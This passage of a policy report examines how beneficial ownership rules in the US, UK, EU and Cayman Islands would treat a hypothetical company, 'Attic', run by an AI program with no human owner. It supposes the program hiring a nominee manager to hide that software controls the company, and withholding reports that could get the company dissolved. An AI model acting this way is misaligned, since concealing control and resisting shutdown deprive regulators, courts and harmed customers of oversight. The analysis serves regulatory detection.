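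| Attic's arrangement | Ownership | Control by other means | Senior managing official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is the sole member and can change the agreement | Ana | Not needed | Not needed |
| Ana is the sole member but is locked out | Ana, with doubt about her control | Anyone who can direct the program | The manager, if there is one |
| 1,000 members, all locked out | Nobody | Anyone who can direct the program | The manager, if there is one |
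| No members, but Ana can alter the program | Nobody | Ana | Not needed |
| No members or manager, and nobody can alter the program | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| The same, but with Ben as hired manager | Nobody | Nobody | Ben |

Attic East and Attic West, which own each other, would produce the same results as a company without members.

### A name that means little, or no name

If Attic hired Ben as its senior managing official to follow the program's orders, a register could truthfully list him in that post. The entry would not show that he took his orders from software. A careful reader might notice that it listed a manager and no owner, but many companies with scattered shareholders have the same kind of entry.

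The rules on nominees would probably not reveal this either. FATF defines a nominator, the party a nominee acts for, as an individual or a legal person. A program is neither, so Ben would have no nominator to disclose. If the program sent its instructions through a second AI-run company, Ben could name that company, but the search for that company's beneficial owner would run into the same difficulty.

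Israel's delegation raised another gap in the definition of a beneficial owner while FATF was revising its instructions to evaluators. According to the FATF draft, Israel noted that the definition covers companies and trusts but not a customer who is an individual. The secretariat replied that the group discussing the draft had no authority to change the definition. The gap could matter if Ben opened an account in his own name for the program to use. If the definition were extended to individuals, a bank would have to look for another human behind Ben, but not for a program.

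Without Ben, Attic could fill in an ownership form truthfully only if the form let it state that it had no beneficial owner or manager. Although it would have concealed nothing, it could not supply the information that Recommendation 24 requires, and FATF expects countries to penalise companies that fail to supply it.

### What FATF has said about AI

FATF has discussed AI agents but does not appear to have said anything publicly about a company that an AI controls. Its fullest discussion of agents is in *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 paper on emerging risks. The paper defines AI agents as "autonomous systems capable of making decisions and taking actions without human intervention", which would fit the program running Attic. In the scenarios that follow, however, criminals use agents as tools.

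In one scenario, AI agents recruit and manage people who lend their bank accounts, then move money through hundreds of those accounts. In another, a sanctions specialist at a firm that sells company services has an AI system search for countries with weak rules. The paper also warns that AI-generated networks of shell companies could delay investigators. In all of these cases, a human criminal would still be involved, though harder to find. Even when FATF considers a future AI with human-like reasoning, it is concerned with what criminals might do with it.

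The paper does report a related failure of identity checks in one country, where fraudsters used deepfakes of news presenters to promote shares in a fraudulent firm, then moved the proceeds into cryptocurrency wallets they had registered with synthetic identities. This made it harder to establish who ultimately owned the wallets. A company could similarly enter the name of a nonexistent person in a beneficial ownership register, so requiring a natural person's name does not guarantee that the person exists.

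AI can also help with detection. A bank that was suspicious of a company's transactions asked the company for photographs of its premises. The bank's software found that the background of the photographs closely resembled a forged document from an earlier high-risk customer, and the bank concluded that the business was probably fictitious. A check like this could expose a shell company that pretended to trade, but it would not help with Attic, which has real customers.

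FATF's general rule on new technology, Recommendation 15, requires countries and financial firms to assess the risks of new products. A government could use it to study AI-run companies without waiting for FATF to change its definition of beneficial owner. However, the assessment would not settle who should be listed in the register as the beneficial owner of such a company.

Judging by published accounts, FATF's plenary of October 28–30, 2026, did not take up the question either. Delegates agreed to speed up work on cryptocurrency rules and approved a report on scam compounds, where criminal groups run large-scale online fraud, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). FATF's president, Giles Thomson, mentioned AI at the press conference, but as a way to impersonate people convincingly (The Tribune's *FATF removes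 Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). The cryptocurrency review could still affect a program that has only a wallet, because the review will examine how well countries supervise the exchanges where such a program might convert its coins.

The closest precedent may be decentralised finance, in which software provides services such as lending and currency exchange. According to PYMNTS's *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules* (2026), FATF warned in July 2026 that some platforms were escaping anti-money-laundering rules by calling themselves decentralised while remaining centralised in practice. The same reasoning would apply to Ana if she claimed that Attic ran itself but kept the power to change its program. It does not settle how to treat software that no one actually controls.

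### Whether a missing human should be disqualifying

One could argue that FATF does not need a rule for AI controllers, because banks should turn away any company that cannot name a human and registries should refuse to register it. Recommendation 10 already comes close to requiring this of banks. A bank that cannot complete its checks must turn the customer away or end the relationship, and must consider filing a report of suspicious activity.

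Lacking an owner would be a poor reason on its own to refuse a company. Many large companies have no controlling shareholder, and a charity may have no owners at all, but they have directors or managers who make decisions. Companies with no one to name under any of the three tests are much rarer. Refusing only those would inconvenience few legitimate businesses, mainly shelf companies waiting for a buyer and family companies whose last owner has just died, and a grace period would accommodate both.

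Such a rule would be harder to enforce at a registry than at a bank. Attic has a human owner on the day Ana forms it, so the registry has no reason to refuse. When she leaves, the company should report the change within about a month, but only the program is left to do so. If it sends nothing, Ana's name stays on the register. A truthful report could lead the state to dissolve the company, so a program built to keep Attic running would have a reason not to send one. The duty to report would therefore have to fall on Ana as well.

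A refusal rule also works best against companies that admit they have no human. Attic could get around it by hiring Ben, perhaps for as little as Lu Zhang was paid. The register would then contain a verified name that didn't reveal what controls Attic, whereas a blank entry would have alerted anyone who saw it.

Refusing an AI-run company that names no human still seems the better default. A blank entry is useful only if somebody looks at it, whereas refusal forces the company to find a human, whom a court can order to hand over records or stop signing payments even if that person does not control the company.

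FATF could strengthen the control test by adding a question to its guidance about who can change or stop the software that runs the company. Delaware's draft bill would require an applicant to swear that it can terminate its AI agent. If registers recorded the person with that power, Ana would have to find a successor before she left, or the company would have to report that it had none. Ben could still lie, but a registry official or bank employee could ask him to pause the program for an hour, which would test his control of Attic as a passport check cannot.

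## How well ownership registers work in practice

A registry can ask who can stop Attic's software only if Attic must report to it. In Britain or the European Union, a company like Attic would have to report who owns it. It would not have to do so in the United States, whose LLC laws Bayern relies on. In August 2026, the Treasury permanently exempted every American company from reporting its owners to the federal government.

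### The American register from 2021 to 2026

Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act on January 1, 2021, over President Trump's veto, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The Act required FinCEN to build a register of companies' beneficial owners, mainly for law enforcement. It exempted 23 kinds of organization, most of which already give similar information to a regulator, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. Other companies had to name each individual who owned at least 25 percent of the company or had substantial control over it. Those formed from 2024 onward also had to name whoever filed their formation papers.

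If Ana had formed Attic in 2024, the company would have had ninety days to name her in a report to FinCEN. The report would not have revealed that a program ran the company, because the company itself supplied the information, but FinCEN would have had a record of the founder. A bank has such a record only if the founder was still with the company when it opened its account.

The US ownership register had little time to work before the government exempted American companies. FinCEN's reporting rule under the Corporate Transparency Act took effect in January 2024 and gave most of the roughly 32 million companies it covered a year to file. Four weeks before that deadline, a federal judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide, and another judge suspended the rule in January 2025. By February 18 neither order was in force, and FinCEN set a new deadline of March 21. On March 2 the Treasury announced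 that it would not enforce the Act against American citizens or companies. An interim rule exempted them later that month, and the final rule took effect on August 14, 2026.

A company now has to report its owners only if it was formed abroad and has registered to do business in an American state, and it has to name only its foreign owners. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of such companies at about 20,000. A foreign company whose owners are all American files a report that names no owners, and a foreign company with no human owning or controlling it would presumably file a report that looked the same.

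FinCEN also plans a one-time deletion of the information it has already collected about American companies and individuals. It won't delete information it receives after February 10, 2027. If Attic had reported Ana in 2024, the deletion would include her entry.

### Treasury's reasons and the objections

The Corporate Transparency Act lets the Treasury exempt a class of companies only if it finds that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to law enforcement. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree. In FinCEN's interim rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), the Treasury made both findings for all American companies.

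The Treasury's main reason for the exemption was cost. FinCEN had estimated that companies would spend $21.7 billion in labor on their first reports, or about $670 each, and the Treasury considered the vast majority of small businesses legitimate. It acknowledged that the exemption could help criminals, but said that banks would still have to ask new corporate customers about their owners.

The Treasury went further in the final rule, admitting that it had been "inadequately appreciative of business burden" when it wrote the original rule, according to Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* (2026). Some commenters objected that Congress had meant American companies to report. Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* (2026) reports that the Treasury replied that the Act calls for a "balancing test" between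 useful information and burden. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the change would not compromise national security.

On October 27, 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn both rules. According to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026), they argue that a power to grant exemptions cannot cover more than 99.9 percent of the companies that would otherwise report, and that the Treasury did not adequately explain why it departed from its earlier findings. Open Ownership, a group that promotes ownership registers, makes the related point in its *Comment on the United States Corporate Transparency Act interim final rule* (2025) that Congress debated the law for twenty years without seriously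 considering a broad exemption for domestic companies.

Critics object that criminals can avoid reporting by using an American company, which is exempt. People abroad can generally form one in the same way as residents. According to Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026), the states point out that a foreign company can avoid reporting by setting up an American subsidiary. CREW (2025), a watchdog group in Washington, asked how officials could know, without collecting owners' names, that an American company was not a shell for foreign interests. In FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury’s Rule Rolling Back Protections*, the director of an association of prosecutors says the exemption has made it much harder to tell criminals from legitimate businesses.

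The cost argument has some merit for a family restaurant, although FinCEN expected total costs to fall to about $5.6 billion a year after the first year. Cost does not justify exempting a Delaware LLC owned entirely by people in Panama from reporting, when a Panamanian company with the same owners must name them if it registers in Delaware.

The Treasury's argument that banks will catch what the register misses has weakened since it was made. In February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to repeat their checks on owners. According to Bisanz and colleagues, FinCEN also accepts that the law requires it to revise the remaining bank rule. It still calls the check at account opening an important control. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports the American Bankers Association's view that banks alone cannot carry the burden of identifying the owners of risky companies. GAO recommended that the Treasury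 look for ways to fill the gap, and the Treasury disagreed.

If the states win their lawsuit against FinCEN's rule, American companies may have to report their beneficial owners again. The states have also asked the court to stop the deletion, though it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun it, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026).

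Other litigants want the Supreme Court to strike down the Act itself. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, and petitions for review were pending in August 2026. More than two dozen Republican attorneys general support review because they think regulating companies belongs to the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). If the Act survives, a later administration could restore the reporting duty without asking Congress.

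### What the states ask

GAO found that thirty states require an LLC to report the names and addresses of its members or managers. A few jurisdictions require more: Kansas requires the name of every member with at least 5 percent of an LLC's capital, and Washington, D.C., requires the name of anyone who owns more than 10 percent or has control. But D.C. accepts another company as the beneficial owner, so two companies such as Attic East and Attic West could each name the other.

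Delaware collects no information about an LLC's members or managers. Since 2019 it has required registered agents to take steps to verify the identity of the customer who forms a company, including by checking government lists such as the sanctions list. Ana would pass because she is a real person with nothing to hide at that stage. The agent would then have her name on file, unless a lawyer had formed the company for her.

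New York tried to do more with its LLC Transparency Act, which came into force in January 2026 and created an ownership database for officials. Pillsbury (2026) describes it as the first state measure of its kind. But the legislature had borrowed the federal definition of a reporting company, so when the Treasury removed American companies from that definition, it also removed them from New York's law, which now covers only LLCs formed abroad. Greendyk (2026) reports in *A Holiday Present For New York LLCs* that Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed amendments to the law.

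Attic would therefore file no ownership report with the federal government, Delaware or New York, whether it was Ana's ordinary business or the memberless company Bayern describes. Ana would not have to tell any of them if she withdrew.

### The British register and its identity checks

Britain has had a public register of "people with significant control" since 2016. It covers anyone who holds more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, or who controls the company in other ways. A company can state that it has no such person, which would be the truthful entry for an AI-run company with no human owner. Anyone can read these entries online for free.

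For years Companies House, the UK registry, published what companies sent in without checking it. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness analyzed the data and found about 4,000 owners whose recorded age was under two. It also found nearly 3,000 companies that had improperly named a tax-haven company as their owner. Outsiders could discover that the register was unreliable only because it was public. No campaign group could have found similar errors in American companies' filings with FinCEN, because those filings are not public.

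On November 18, 2025, Britain began requiring company directors and people with significant control to verify their identities. According to Companies House, they can do this online with photo identification, such as a biometric passport or a British driving licence. They receive a personal code, which a new director must supply when forming a company or joining a board. An AI that wanted to form a British company would therefore first need an identifiable person to act as director.

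A new owner can appear on the register before verifying their identity. Companies House then sends the owner a letter, and they have until fourteen days after its date to verify, according to the registry's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026). Filing documents is the step that software could most easily do alone, but Irwin Mitchell's *Identity verification* reports that Companies House has postponed the checks on people who file until at least November 2026.

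People already on the register had a year to comply. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of people with significant control had given Companies House a verified identity by the end of June 2026. The registry began pressing the rest in August. Most are unlikely to be criminals. For example, ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* notes that someone who is both a director and an owner must enter their verification code for each role and may easily overlook the second.

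The scheme has also disrupted ordinary filing. According to Law Debenture's *Companies House and ECCTA*, the share of companies filing their annual confirmation statement on time dropped to 55 percent. While so many honest people are late, a missing code is weak evidence that something is wrong with a company, though it will become stronger evidence as they catch up.

Like any passport check, verification does not prove that Ben makes the company's decisions, and Lu Zhang could have passed it. However, a director must link the same verified identity to each post, which should make it easier to notice someone who sits on the boards of scores of companies. An AI that used one nominee for all its companies would therefore be more likely to be discovered in Britain.

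### The European Union after the 2022 ruling

In 2018 the EU required member states to open their registers of company owners to the general public. Two challengers from Luxembourg objected that this let anyone with an internet connection see owners' personal information, and on November 22, 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed. It held that unlimited access seriously interfered with privacy and the protection of personal data, and went further than fighting money laundering required. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days.

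The Court did not object to narrower access. It accepted that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data, as do people about to do business with a company. A 2024 directive builds on this distinction. Governments had until July 2026 to open their registers to public authorities, institutions with anti-money-laundering duties, and journalists and others who can show a legitimate interest, according to *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026).

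Under these rules, Attic's future landlord could probably find out who was behind it before signing a lease. But people would be less likely to discover an AI-run company by accident. Global Witness found the infant owners by searching the whole British register for oddities, and an applicant who must justify an interest may not get enough data for a search like that.

From July 10, 2027, a single EU regulation will set out what companies must report. A company that cannot identify a beneficial owner will have to declare this, explain why, and name its senior managers. British companies can state that they have no controlling person without giving a reason. The explanation is more useful than the declaration for finding AI-run companies, because many businesses with scattered shareholders will make the same declaration. If Attic reported honestly, it would have to write that its last member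 had left and that it followed a program.

The regulation will also cover non-EU companies that buy real estate in the EU, so if Attic bought a building in Germany, it would have to give a German register ownership information that Delaware never required.

Although the law requires an ownership register, Italy's government took its register offline in October 2024, after firms that sell company services and their trade groups challenged its legality. Even the police lost access, so investigators had to use the ordinary business register, which does not record voting rights or other forms of control, and send separate requests to banks and foreign agencies. The Court of Justice was still considering the case in April 2026. While the register was closed, the duty to report owners would have done almost nothing to expose an AI-run company, although Italian banks still had to make their own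 checks.

### Restricted access in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands

Bermuda's Senate passed a new ownership law in September 2025. It moves the central register from the financial regulator to the Registrar of Companies, strengthens verification, and punishes false declarations with fines of up to $250,000 or imprisonment, according to The Royal Gazette's *FATF raises pressure on asset recovery* (2025). Much depended on regulations the government had not yet issued. As of November 2025, access to the register for people with a legitimate interest was planned but not yet in place.

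The Cayman Islands already combines broad registration with controlled access, according to Cayman Compass' *5th Round CFATF Mutual Evaluation*. Its register matters more here than Bermuda's because LoPucki found that a Cayman company could operate without any human in an official role. Such a company may therefore first have to name a human when it is asked who its beneficial owner is. If it gives a false name, an official has to catch it, because the public cannot freely browse the register.

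Closed registers have a legitimate purpose, since wealthy owners may fear kidnapping or blackmail, and the EU's judges took the risk to privacy seriously. But a closed register depends heavily on the officials who run it, and errors like Britain's may remain in it for years because outsiders can't inspect it.

### FATF's ratings and the evidence on misuse

FATF rates each country's laws and how well its system works separately. In 2022, reviewing the previous round of evaluations, it reported that 52 percent of countries had the necessary laws on company ownership but only 9 percent were effective in practice.

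The current round puts even more weight on results, according to FATF (2026). FATF rated the effectiveness of Italy, one of the first countries covered, as substantial in eight of eleven areas but only moderate on corporate transparency. It told Italy to reopen the register or find another quick way for officials to get the information. Italy's investigators still win many money-laundering cases, so a country can be good at catching criminals without a working register, though perhaps later and at greater expense.

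A rating based on written law can quickly go out of date, as it did in the United States. According to the FACT Coalition, FATF upgraded the country to "largely compliant" on company ownership in 2024 because of the Corporate Transparency Act. A year later the Treasury exempted nearly every company the Act covered, and FATF counted the missing reports against the country in its December 2026 evaluation.

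It is harder to show that registers prevent misuse. In the interim rule, FinCEN conceded that it had been unable to do the quantitative analysis needed to value the ownership data, and called its estimates "partially speculative". This weakens the claims of both the Treasury and the register's supporters, since neither could measure the register's benefits. Findley and colleagues saw no large fall in anonymous offers in their tests after a decade of new ownership laws.

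Those tests measured how easily a customer could get a company, and a register might still help investigators after a crime. FATF's evaluation of Italy supports this, as it found that losing the register had made it harder to follow criminal groups' money. GAO also describes cases in which people used shell companies to hide their identities while laundering money from drugs, cybercrime and fraud. These cases show that concealment is a real problem, but not how many of the culprits would have given a register accurate information.

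### Where an AI-run company would be caught

The table shows where Attic would first have a problem under each system if it had no human owner or manager and answered every question honestly.

| Place | At formation | When someone checks the register | At a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Delaware) | No, because Ana is still there | No ownership entry to check | Yes, because it cannot name a person in control |
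| United Kingdom | Yes, because it needs a human director with a verified identity | Not reached | Not reached |
| EU from July 2027 | Yes where the law requires a human director, as in Germany | Yes, if an official reads the explanation for having no owner | Yes |
| Cayman Islands | Not necessarily, because no human official is required | Yes, if an official questions the missing owner | Yes |

If Attic hired Ben as its manager or director, it could pass most of these checks without anyone learning that he followed a program's instructions.

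Attic would then most likely be discovered only after it had harmed someone, and how soon the victim found a person to question would depend on the register. If Attic were British, a customer who lost files to it could look up Ben's name the same day. In the EU, the customer might have to apply and prove a legitimate interest. In Delaware, the customer would have to sue Attic and ask a court to order the registered agent or the bank to produce its records, which might name only Ana, who had left years earlier.
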